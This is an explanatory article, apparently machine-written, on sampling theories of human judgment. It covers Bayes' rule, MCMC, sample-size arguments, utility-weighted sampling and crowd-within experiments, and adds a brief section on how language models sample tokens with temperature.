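# Sampling models of human reasoning and their use with language models

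## Bayesian inference, sampling and the puzzle of human error

Sampling models are theories in cognitive science about how people judge and decide under uncertainty. They propose that people bring a few possible answers to mind at random, likelier answers more often than unlikely ones, and judge from these instead of calculating with probabilities. Each of these answers is called a sample. Many well-known errors of judgment would then follow from how few samples people draw and where they start sampling. Some researchers have since proposed that a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, might supply samples that resemble those of a human mind.

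Sampling theories answer a puzzle that built up over several decades. Cognitive scientists explain a good deal of human behaviour with Bayesian models, which assume that people weigh evidence as probability theory prescribes. These models predict how people perceive speech sounds, sort objects into categories and infer causes from a pattern of events. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists eleven such domains in its entry on Bayesian models. Yet the same people often go wrong when asked explicitly about probability. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1972 that people tend to judge by the evidence in front of them and neglect base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with. People also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Researchers on the University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project, the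 source of much of the work in this field, started by asking why the brain is so bad at probability if it is Bayesian.

One response is to deny that there is a puzzle. Critics of Bayesian models point out that the modeller chooses which prior beliefs to attribute to people, and with enough freedom in that choice a model can fit almost anything. Defenders reply that they can measure those beliefs separately or test them in new experiments. They also note that the successful models mostly concern tasks in which nobody asks for a number, whereas Kahneman and Tversky asked for explicit judgments. This last point has some merit, but it does not explain the systematic errors, because a difference between tasks does not predict their direction. *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain* (Chater, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) offers a more ambitious reconciliation. It hypothesises that the brain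 holds no probabilities and instead approximates the Bayesian answer with samples from memory or mental simulation, and that this approximation fails in recognisable ways.

### Bayes' rule and its cost

Bayes' rule prescribes how to revise a belief when evidence arrives. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h), which is its probability before the evidence, and a likelihood P(d | h), which is the probability of seeing the data d if h is true. The rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over all hypotheses:

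P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

The result is the posterior probability of h. The posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses together make up the posterior distribution.

In a group of 1,000 people, 10 have a disease. A test comes back positive for 8 of the 10 and for 95 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 103 people with positive results, 8 are ill, so the probability that a person with a positive result has the disease is 8/103, or about 7.8%. In percentages, the prior is 1%, and the likelihood of a positive result is 80% for ill people and 9.6% for healthy people. Bayes' rule then gives 0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096), which is again about 0.078. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage used these figures in experiments in 1995. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reports that around half of the answers were correct when the question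 gave head counts, and fewer were correct when it gave probabilities.

With two hypotheses, the denominator has two terms. Now suppose that a doctor considers thirty conditions, any of which the patient may or may not have. Each hypothesis is then a combination of conditions, and there are 2³⁰ of those, a little over a billion. Ten more conditions multiply the number by about a thousand. The numerator is still easy to compute because it involves only one hypothesis, but the denominator, or normalising constant, has a term for every hypothesis. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) notes that the computation needed for this constant grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

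### From a sum to a count

Monte Carlo methods replace the sum with a count. If the posterior probability of rain is 0.6 and someone can draw hypotheses at random from the posterior, about six draws in ten will be rain, and that proportion serves as an estimate. When the draws are independent (no draw affects any other), the typical error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true probability and N is the number of samples. For p = 0.6, this is about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.015 with a thousand. The formula does not include the size of the hypothesis space. *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* (2017) says the main attraction of sampling is that the amount of computation depends on the number of samples rather than the size of the hypothesis space, though small samples introduce biases.

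Drawing samples from the posterior seems to require knowing it already. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that physicists devised in the 1950s, avoids this problem by making random changes to the current sample instead of drawing each one afresh. Sanborn (2024) explains in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that the algorithm only ever compares two hypotheses, so the normalising constant cancels.

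The most common version is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, and three hypotheses are enough to show how it works. Someone looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. The day may be sunny, it may rain, or there may be a forest fire nearby. The numbers are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of grey clouds | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.72 | 0.125 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
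| Rain | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Fire | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

To fill in the last column one must add up the products (0.30) and divide by the total. The algorithm needs only the products. Put the hypotheses in a row, in the order sun, rain, fire, and let the sampler move only between neighbours:

1. Begin with a current state. Here it is fire.
2. Toss a coin to go left or right along the row. Left of fire is rain, so rain becomes the proposal. (Right of fire there is nothing, and in that case the sampler stays where it is and records fire once more.)
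3. Compute the acceptance ratio, the proposal's product divided by the current state's product: 0.18/0.03 = 6.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, accept the proposal. If it is less than 1, accept with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay and record the current state again.

So the sampler moves to rain. If the next toss selects fire, the ratio is 0.03/0.18, or one sixth, so five times out of six the sampler stays at rain and records it a second time. If the toss selects sun instead, the ratio is one half, so the sampler moves half the time. The sampler therefore visits unlikely hypotheses only rarely and briefly.

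The visits settle into the right proportions because, in the long run, the sampler moves between any two states equally often in each direction. It spends 0.6 of its time on rain and moves from there to sun a quarter of the time (half the tosses point to sun, and the sampler accepts half of those proposals), so moves from rain to sun make up 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 of all steps. It spends 0.3 of its time on sun and moves from there to rain half the time, which also gives 0.15. Statisticians call this detailed balance, and it holds here because the coin is fair. If the sampler were more likely to propose some moves than their reverse, the ratio would need a correction. *An Overview of Bayesian Methods for Neural Spike Train Analysis* gives the full formula, in which the probability of accepting a move from Z to Z′ is the smaller of 1 and [p(Z′)g(Z′ → Z)] / [p(Z)g(Z → Z′)], where p is the target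 probability and g is the probability of proposing the move.

Local sampling, in which each new sample tends to lie near the last, is appealing as a theory of the mind because a person needs to hold only one hypothesis at a time. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who thinks the animal in a picture is a cheetah, considers a small change to that idea (a leopard), and either adopts it or keeps the original.

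### Correlated samples and the pull of the start

Local sampling produces autocorrelated samples, meaning that each value in the series correlates with earlier ones. If someone drew the weather hypotheses independently, two successive samples would agree 46% of the time (0.3² + 0.6² + 0.1²). In the chain above they agree 60% of the time, because the sampler often stays put and never jumps straight from sun to fire. A correlated sample adds less information than an independent one, so this chain needs roughly 270 samples to estimate the probability of fire as precisely as 100 independent draws would.

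The starting point also affects the sampler's early answers. The sampler began at fire, whose correct probability is 0.10. The probability that it is at fire is 0.50 after one step, 0.29 after two, 0.19 after three and 0.15 after four. It takes about ten steps to come within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct value. Someone who stopped after two steps and reported the current state would answer "fire" nearly three times as often as they should, and "sun" less than half as often.

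*A simple introduction to Markov Chain Monte–Carlo sampling* (van Ravenzwaaij, Cassey and Brown, 2016) gives an example in which a lecturer wants to know the average test score of a student population. The lecturer has seen a single score of 100, so the posterior is a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The sampler proposes each new value by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the current one. From a good starting value, 500 steps recovered the curve fairly well, with a standard deviation of 16.96. The chain took about 80 steps to reach the right region when it started at 250, and about 300 when it started at 650. Step size also matters, because very small steps move the chain slowly and very large ones mostly land on implausible values, which the sampler rejects.

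A bad starting point can distort the early samples, so statisticians discard them. A person who has to answer within seconds may have only early samples. Sanborn and his co-authors therefore expect the starting point to influence people's answers, and they count anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, as one such effect.

There is no general guarantee about how long a sampler must run to give a good answer, though enthusiasts for sampling have sometimes written as if there were. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij consider the problem of finding the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses given the evidence. This problem is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no method that solves every case in a reasonable time and expect that none exists. Finding a combination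 with close to the highest probability is also NP-hard. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that algorithms that seem fast are fast only on a restricted set of problems, and that a modeller who relies on them should state the restriction and show that human problems meet it. One such restriction is on how densely the variables depend on one another.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves a related result for a decision maker who knows how the world produces a signal but still has to work out what the signal implies. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient procedure picks the best action after every possible signal, even when only two signals can occur, unless a single action is best whatever the state of the world. Nor can an efficient procedure guarantee a nearly best action after every signal, if the guarantee must improve on ignoring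 the signal. Sampling becomes efficient if the decision maker accepts approximately good performance with high probability and the number of possible signals stays within a known limit. This partly supports the sampling theorists. A mind that samples can do well on most occasions when the number of possible signals is suitably limited, but it will sometimes fail badly on signals that are hard to interpret.

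### What the mind computes and how

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically carried out. The first question belongs to the computational level and the second to the algorithmic level. Many procedures can serve the same goal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on levels of analysis gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A person might calculate and compare every expected value, follow a rule of thumb such as picking the option that is best in the most likely case, or imagine a few outcomes and average them.

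Bayesian models describe reasoning at the computational level, which means they specify what conclusion the evidence warrants but not how people reach it. Sampling models are theories of how people reach it, and they usually use a Bayesian model to describe the goal. *Bridging Levels of Analysis for Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (Griffiths, Vul and Sanborn, 2012) presents Monte Carlo sampling as a link between Bayesian models and cognitive and neural processes.

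Evidence for the Bayesian model is not by itself evidence for sampling, because other methods also approximate the posterior. Variational methods, for example, replace the posterior with a simpler distribution and typically involve no randomness. To distinguish these methods, researchers have to look at behavior that the Bayesian model does not specify, such as how much a person's answers vary, how each answer depends on the previous one, and which errors appear when time is short.

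A sampler gives different answers to the same question, and so do people. Errors in seeing or responding explain only part of this variation. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment by Jan Drugowitsch and co-workers (2016), in which participants combined several visual cues to decide between categories. Some trials were repeated exactly, so the experimenters could separate consistent mistakes from random ones. They attributed two-thirds of the variability in behaviour to randomness in the inference itself. This result is consistent with sampling, but also with any other procedure that makes random errors in its calculations. In a later comparison of models for visual search, simple sampling ranked only third. The Warwick researchers also acknowledged at the outset that different authors had used different algorithms to explain different biases, and that the existing data were not enough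 to decide between them.

### Tokens and temperature

With a language model, the sampling procedure is known exactly, because engineers wrote it. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

The program draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text as its input. The denominator is again a sum over all possibilities, but a vocabulary is small enough for a computer to add up every term, so the program can draw the next token directly, without a Markov chain. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so the program generates an answer token by token instead of listing all the possible answers.

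T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. If the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.6, "sun" 0.3 and "fire" 0.1 at T = 1, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of "rain" approaches 1. Changing T concentrates or spreads out the probabilities but leaves the model's scores and the order of the tokens the same.

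Two separate runs of a language model on the same prompt are independent draws, because neither run's output is part of the other's input. Within a single reply, each token depends on all the tokens before it, so if the model lists ten answers in one reply, earlier answers can influence later ones.

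## How many samples a good decision needs

People often behave as if they had drawn only one or two samples, whereas statisticians who need a precise estimate draw hundreds or thousands. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued in 2008 that a model with two samples per person differs in kind from a Bayesian model. Vul, Goodman and colleagues replied in *One and Done?* (2014) that people mostly need to make choices, which require much less precision than estimates. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel to the airport needs to know which is probably quicker, but would make the same choice whether the probability was 65% or 75%.

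### Choosing by majority

Suppose that, on the driver's evidence, the bridge is quicker with probability p = 0.7. A driver who could consult the whole posterior distribution would take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. A driver who samples imagines the traffic N times and takes whichever route wins more often. If N is odd, so that there are no ties, the probability of choosing the bridge is

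q = Σ [N! / (j! (N − j)!)] × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ

where j, the number of samples that favour the bridge, runs over every whole number from just above N/2 up to N. The driver is right after choosing the bridge on a day when the bridge is quicker, or the tunnel on a day when the tunnel is, so

P(right) = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

With one sample, q is 0.7 and the driver is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three samples, the driver chooses the bridge if at least two favour it, so q rises to 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784 and the driver is right about 61% of the time. A second sample alone would not improve accuracy, because it can only agree with the first or produce a tie.

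A probability of 0.7 is close to the worst case for a small sample, because even the full posterior hardly helps when p is near 0.5, and a single sample almost always gives the answer when p is near 1. Vul and colleagues assume that problems with every p from 0.5 to 1 are equally common. Averaged over these problems, P(right) is 3/4 − 1/(4(N + 2)) for odd N. Guessing is right 50% of the time, one sample 67%, three samples 70%, and the full posterior 75%. The first sample therefore provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

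### Adding the cost of time

Samples take time that the person could spend on other decisions. The table is again for p = 0.7, with an assumed 2 seconds to act and 0.2 seconds per sample.

| Samples per decision | Right | Decisions per hour | Right answers per hour | Right minus wrong per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 1,800 | 900 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 1,636 | 949 | 262 |
| 3 | 61% | 1,385 | 850 | 315 |
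| 5 | 63% | 1,200 | 762 | 323 |
| 7 | 65% | 1,059 | 688 | 317 |

One sample per decision earns the most reward when errors carry no penalty. When the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, five samples per decision is best, though three and seven do almost as well.

The result depends on the ratio of action time to sample time, which is 10 here. Averaged over all values of p, one sample is best at ratios between 3 and 39 if errors carry no penalty, and at any ratio below 9 if they carry the equal penalty. Vul and colleagues report similar results, with one sample best below a ratio of about 10 in the penalty case. They say sampling starts to beat guessing at a ratio of 2, but their assumptions imply 3.

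A person doesn't have to fix the number of samples in advance. Someone whose first three samples all favour the bridge can skip the fourth and fifth. Vul and colleagues tried two rules for when to stop: when one option leads by a set number of votes, or when one option reaches a set total. Both rules led to slightly higher rewards than a fixed number of samples when each sample took little time, but the average number of samples hardly changed.

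With 4, 8, 16 or 32 options and no penalty for errors, one sample was still best over a wide range of sampling times. As each sample took less time, the best number rose faster than it did with two options, to as many as 75 in the range tested. It also rose with the logarithm of the number of options, while accuracy fell. People's response times rise with the logarithm of the number of options too, a pattern known as the Hick–Hyman law, and their accuracy falls when experimenters let them trade accuracy for speed.

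Some answers lie on a continuous scale, such as how long to wait for a late friend. Here Vul and colleagues assume a bell-shaped posterior with standard deviation σP and a reward that falls off with distance from the truth along another bell curve, of width σU. A person who answers with the mean of N samples can then expect a reward proportional to

σU / √(σU² + σP²(1 + 1/N))

They found that one sample was best whenever the ratio was below 10. At higher ratios, one was still best for very easy tasks, like dropping a ball of paper into a bin an inch below the hand, and for very hard ones, like throwing it into a bin on the street from the Empire State Building. For tasks in between, the best number rose to about 70 at very high ratios. The formula gives the same result for easy tasks but not for hard ones. However small the chance of success, averaging many samples instead of using one raises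 the expected reward by up to 41%. At a ratio of 10, two samples earn about 6% more than one, so the advice to stop at one is too strong, although the best number at that ratio is still very small.

### The premises

This reasoning is an example of resource-rational analysis, which explains how people think as the best use of limited time and computation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the method's main step as adding the cost of thinking to the agent's utility function, alongside the results the agent wants. The conclusions therefore depend on how accurate the assumed costs are. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) made the general case for the method in *Resource-rational analysis*. Infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation, so the paper combines limits on what a mind can do with principles of rationality to narrow them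 down.

Vul and colleagues assumed rather than measured how long a sample takes. They consider a ratio near 10 reasonable because most experimental trials last a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation. They add that samples also take effort and energy, which is a further reason to draw fewer. Reusing samples is a reason to draw more. Someone who settles on a rule for sorting objects and applies it to ten of them spends a tenth as much sampling time on each decision, so extra samples could be worthwhile.

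The calculation also assumes that another decision of equal value always follows. This is true in a laboratory session with hundreds of trials, but much less so when choosing a surgeon. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 leaves the best N unchanged, because it scales the payoff for every N equally. Vul and colleagues predict that people will sample more when the stakes are higher, but this follows only if people could spend the time on something else whose value stays fixed.

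They use "sample" to mean an exact, independent draw from the posterior, and they expect such a draw to be slow. A local sampler needs many steps to produce one. The weather sampler in the previous section took about ten steps before its starting point had little effect. If each step took 0.2 seconds, a draw would take 2 seconds and the ratio would fall from 10 to 1. At a ratio of 1, guessing is the best policy if errors carry no penalty. A person could instead stop early and accept an answer biased towards the starting point, but the accuracy formula would then no longer apply. Kwisthout and colleagues' objection also still applies, because the argument assumes that people can draw from the posterior at all.

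Finally, the formula assumes the posterior is correct. Suppose the driver gives the bridge a probability of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.4. One sample then leads to the right choice 46% of the time, three samples 44%, and the full posterior 40%. Vul and colleagues point out that a faulty model lowers the value of extra samples, which is one more reason to take few. With a faulty model, a choice can also be poor even if it is nearly optimal given the person's beliefs.

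### When one outcome matters far more than the rest

The two-option calculation gives every right answer the same value, which is far from true in Russian roulette. Someone who draws one sample will imagine an empty chamber five times out of six, and play. *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) gives survival a value of 1 and death −10⁹. A person who samples outcomes according to their probability would need 51 samples to decline the game 99.99% of the time. They would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of thinking of a one-in-a-million disaster at all.

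Their solution is to sample outcomes by importance. In utility-weighted sampling, the proposal distribution, from which the person draws candidate outcomes, is

g(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o, u(o) is its value to the person, and ū is a reference value such as the average of past outcomes. Extreme outcomes therefore come to mind more often than their probability warrants. The person partly corrects for this by giving each sampled outcome the weight w = 1/|u(o) − ū| and estimating the value of the action as Σ w × u(o) / Σ w.

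This estimate is deliberately biased. Its expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. As N grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N² and the variance only in proportion to 1/N, so Lieder and colleagues look for the distribution that minimises the variance. The ideal distribution would use the action's true expected value as its reference point, but the person is still trying to find that value, so ū stands in for it. In Russian roulette with ū = 0, the first sample is death more than 99.99% of the time, and one sample is enough. The estimate makes the game look about six times as bad as it is, but this doesn't harm the decision.

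The same bias would make people overestimate how often extreme things happen. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 online participants how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and dropped 22 who failed attention checks. Estimates for murder averaged about 160 times the true figure, while those for headaches were 4% too low. Across 37 events, overestimation rose with how extreme people judged the event to be (a rank correlation of 0.46). But most of the extreme events were also rare, and people tend to overestimate rare events anyway. An earlier experiment by Madan and co-workers (2014) avoids this problem because participants chose repeatedly between doors, some of which led to an extreme or a moderate outcome with equal probability. The extreme outcomes tended to come to mind first, and participants judged the extreme loss to be more frequent than the moderate outcome.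 *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports a related effect on choice. People usually avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, but this pattern reverses when they learn about equally likely outcomes from experience.

Utility-weighted sampling also reproduces the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When both options lose a 66% chance of $2,400, the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This reversal violates expected utility theory. When comparing two options, the model samples pairs of outcomes in proportion to their probability times the difference in value. In the first choice, 42% of the samples involve the 1% chance of nothing. The rest involve a $100 difference, which noise in the model's values can hide. The model therefore picks the sure $2,400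 in 56% of cases. In the second choice, it picks the $2,500 gamble in 50.4% of cases. Its preference reverses in the same direction as people's, but the effect is much smaller.

On 60 new gambles from a prediction tournament, Lieder and colleagues' model had a mean squared error of 0.027. Cumulative prospect theory, the standard descriptive account of risky choice, had an error of 0.084, but a version with added randomness and rescaled values had an error of 0.012. Although Lieder and colleagues' model was not the most accurate, it has the advantage that the distortion follows from a limit on samples, whereas in the other models it is built in to fit the data.

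The model needs an extra assumption to account for how people treat rare events. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned from experience gave extreme outcomes too much weight and rare ones too little, and the effect of rarity was considerably larger. Outcomes that were both rare and extreme still received too little weight, though the neglect was milder. Lieder and colleagues can explain this neglect by assuming that people sometimes never encounter a rare outcome, or forget it. If so, a sampler that draws on memory only partly protects against the disasters that motivated the model.

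### Do people take few samples because samples are costly?

To find out what people actually do, Vul and colleagues looked at 25 earlier studies in which participants repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay. Many people choose each option about as often as it pays, as someone who took one sample before each choice would. Participants came closer to always choosing the better option when there was more to gain from doing so. The number of samples, inferred from their choices by assuming that people sample, had a correlation of 0.61 with the stakes (on logarithmic scales). The same trend would appear if people simply made fewer careless errors when more money was at stake. The stakes and the inferred number of samples also both depend on the probability that the better option pays, which may account for part of the correlation.

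The number of samples people take seems to depend on difficulty as well as money. In *Think again?*, Hamrick, Smith and Griffiths (2015) had people judge whether a bouncing ball would go through a hole, and varied the size of the hole and the margin of the shot. They concluded that people run more mental simulations when the outcome is more uncertain, as they would under a sensible stopping rule.

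A larger test of incentives was less favourable. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. Their 1,236 participants, college students in Nairobi, did tasks that measured four biases, including base-rate neglect and anchoring. Response times rose by 40%, but performance improved very little or not at all. A sampler would not gain much from 40% more samples either. Going from five samples to seven adds only about 1.5 percentage points when p is 0.7. But the argument that more samples are not worth the time does not explain why people stopped there with a month's income at stake. Their samples may have come from the wrong distribution, in which case drawing more would not have helped.

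People also take few samples when sampling requires almost no time or effort. *Sampling Data, Beliefs, and Actions* (Brockbank, Holdaway and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which participants could try two gambles as often as they liked before choosing one, and typically tried them only a few times. These samples are observations of the world, not samples from the mind, but they show that time and effort are not the only reasons to stop early. A simple answer also doesn't prove that a person could not have considered more possibilities. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) argues that if a task requires only the most probable answer, people may keep that answer and discard the rest of the distribution, even if they could have represented all of it.

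Vul and colleagues do not extend their claim that people use few samples to graded judgments, such as how similar two things are, or to much of perception and movement, where people come closer to the Bayesian ideal. Lieder and colleagues estimated N, the number of samples, by fitting their models to choices, and the best value ranged from 1 to 10 depending on the experiment and the version of the model. They concede that if imagining an outcome takes very little time or effort, people ought to draw many more samples and show much weaker biases. Without independent measurements, they can therefore say only that the biases could be a rational use of resources. They suggest measuring how long a sample takes, for instance from how the variability of people's choices changes with the time available.

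## Are single answers samples from a distribution of beliefs?

Every estimate of sample size so far assumes that a person's answer is a sample. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, the philosopher Thomas Icard gives this assumption, the sampling hypothesis, an exact form. In his account, a person has an internal model of some part of the world that produces possible cases at random. The person's subjective probability for an event is the model's sampling propensity, meaning the proportion of cases it produces that would include the event in the long run. Icard therefore ties a degree of belief to the mechanism behind a person's actions, whereas earlier philosophers such as Frank Ramsey tied it to how far the person is prepared to act on the belief.

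Icard's example is a model of rooms that may contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. There are 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a stove given a sink. The model is a network with a unit for each object and a weight for each pair, ten weights in all. A weight is positive if the two objects tend to occur together and negative if they do not. At each step, the network picks a unit at random, adds up the weights linking it to the units that are on, and switches it on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that sum. After many such steps, which are a form of MCMC, the units that are on make up one imagined room. If the sink unit is kept on throughout, 56% of the imagined rooms have a stove, compared with 30% when every unit is free to change. The ten weights therefore determine all 80 probabilities, although the network stores none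 of them.

Icard counts a propensity as a belief only if it reflects how likely things look to the person, responds to evidence and helps to guide choices. Someone can keep picturing a snake reciting Shakespeare without expecting it to happen, so that propensity is not a belief. Utility-weighted sampling is harder to classify, because it brings disasters to mind far more often than their probability warrants. Icard suggests that the inflated propensity may be the person's real state of uncertainty, since hikers are frightened by snakes they would judge harmless on reflection. This is consistent with his definition, but it makes Lieder and colleagues' model harder to interpret, because that model starts from a separate, undistorted probability for each outcome.

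Not every judgment comes from sampling. Suppose a die has five red sides and one green side. People asked to guess a single throw will say red almost every time. If they drew one sample per guess, they would say green one time in six, and if they took the majority of three samples, about one time in 14. (Icard gives one in 54, which understates the difficulty for the sampling account.) Icard expects people to sample when a problem is fairly hard, but not too hard, and they have a rich model of the subject. Icard admits that this is still vague.

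Discussions of the hypothesis often merge three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the share of people in a group who give each answer matches that answer's posterior probability. The second is that one person's answers to the same question would also match the posterior if one could ask often enough. The third is that the variation arises while the person works out the answer, rather than earlier in perception or later in choosing a response.

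In psychology, probability matching means predicting each outcome as often as it occurs. If A happens on 70% of trials and B on 30%, a group matches when 70% of its predictions are A. This could happen because each member samples, predicting A 70% of the time, or without any sampling, because 70% of members always predict A and the rest always predict B.

### Crowds that know more than their members

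The best-known evidence about groups comes from Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), who asked people in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* to predict a total from one figure. How long will a man live who is now 18? How long is a poem if a friend quotes line 5? If T is the total and t the figure given, their model assumes that t is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and T. Bayes' rule then gives

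P(T | t) ∝ P(T)/T, for T at least as large as t

and the model predicts the median of this posterior. The right way to extrapolate therefore depends on the prior. Lifespans follow a rough bell curve, so the prediction should hardly change until the man is nearly as old as the average lifespan. Most films earn little and a few earn fortunes, so the best prediction multiplies the takings so far by a constant. For the reigns of pharaohs, it adds a roughly constant number of years.

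Between 126 and 197 people answered on each of eight topics, and their median answers followed these patterns closely, except on the reigns of pharaohs. There, the model at first fitted the answers badly when it used the historical distribution of reigns. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then assumed that people knew only the general shape and average of that distribution, and they fitted the rest to the answers.

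Since each participant made only one prediction per topic, the study could show only that the group's median prediction was close to the posterior median. This would also happen if everyone calculated and reported the posterior median without sampling, and it could happen even if nobody knew much. In a reply with the same main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) supposed that each person remembers only k instances, such as the ages at which two relatives died. Their simulated person reports the smallest remembered instance that is at least t. Someone who remembers 40, 80 and 84 would predict that a man of 50 (t = 50) will live to 80. If no instance is large enough, the person adds a fixed percentage to t.

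With k = 2 and a fixed addition of 30%, this model fitted the group medians better than the Bayesian model on six of the eight topics. For cake baking times, its error was less than half the Bayesian model's (0.15 against 0.38 on a normalised scale). It failed on lifespans because it predicted that a man of 96 would live to almost 125, but with an addition of 3% it beat the Bayesian model there too. Mozer and colleagues attribute the accuracy of the medians to the wisdom of crowds. Francis Galton noticed this effect at a livestock show, where visitors' guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

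The journal version of the critique, also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, adds that the answers varied more as if each person knew two instances than as if each knew the whole distribution. This variation does not settle the matter, because people who knew the whole distribution would also disagree a great deal if each reported one random sample from the posterior.

Testing the critique required many answers from each person. In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) had 35 people make 160 predictions each, 20 on each of eight topics in mixed order. After the first question on a topic, the computer chose each new t at random between zero and the person's last answer on that topic. If a person said a film would take 80 million dollars in total, the next question about films might describe one that had taken 31 million so far.

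This procedure exposes what people know. Suppose that a person's answer T follows the prior P(T). The computer then draws t from the likelihood P(t | T), so the pair (T, t) has exactly the probabilities that the Bayesian model assigns to it. If the person now samples a new answer T′ from the posterior P(T′ | t), its probability, added up over every possible t, is

Σ P(t) × P(T′ | t) = P(T′)

which is the prior again. Wherever the questions start, the answers of someone who samples from the posterior will therefore settle into the prior. Someone with two fixed instances will get stuck instead. Once they have given the smaller instance as their answer, every later t lies below it, so they give it again. In simulations, at least 94% of such people had settled on a constant answer after ten questions on every topic except film takings, where 77% had.

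Real people kept responding to the figure they saw. Over the last ten questions, their predictions rose by an average of 0.86 for each unit increase in that figure for film takings, 0.82 for reigns and 0.65 for poems. The slopes were much smaller for lifespans (0.22) and film running times (0.13), but the Bayesian model also predicts fairly constant answers for these topics. The pooled answers resembled the real distributions on most topics. Their average error was 11.1 against simulated samples from the posterior and 30.1 against the two-instance model, though the two-instance model fit slightly better on poems and lifespans.

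Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore rule out any account in which a person relies on the same few instances every time, but people could still use only a few instances per answer. Someone with a large store of memories could retrieve a new handful for each question, favour the smaller values among those that exceed t, and pick one. This is importance sampling, and the experiment could not distinguish it from knowledge of the full distribution. Mozer and colleagues may thus be right that each answer draws on few instances, even if they underestimated how much people know.

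The experiment did not prove that people sample from the posterior. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prior combined with another way of choosing answers could produce the same data. Each person gave only ten late answers per topic, so the experiment showed a match between the answers and the prior only for the pooled group.

### The crowd within

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this more directly in 2008. They asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the countries in the United Nations are African. They asked each question twice and checked whether the average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess.

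The logic is easiest to see if one splits a guess into the truth, a stable error b that the person makes every time, and a fluctuation with variance σ². One guess then has an expected squared error of b² + σ². For the average of two guesses it is

b² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. A person who always reports the same best guess has no fluctuation and gains nothing from averaging. Vul and Pashler found that averaging did help, and Icard reports that it helped more when the guesses came three weeks apart than when they came on the same day. This is what the formula predicts if people who still remember their first answer stay close to it. Vul and Pashler called the effect the crowd within, and concluded that people sample their answers from an internal distribution.

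The result rules out the idea that all variation lies between people, each with one fixed answer. It is weaker evidence about where the variation within a person comes from. Someone with a firm best guess who reports it carelessly will also gain from averaging, because the errors partly cancel. Averaging a large number of guesses from the same person is barely better than averaging two guesses from different people. If fluctuations are independent, this implies that stable differences between people contribute almost as much variance as the fluctuation within a person. The spread of a group's answers is therefore a bad measure of any one member's uncertainty.

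### Children who stick to their guesses

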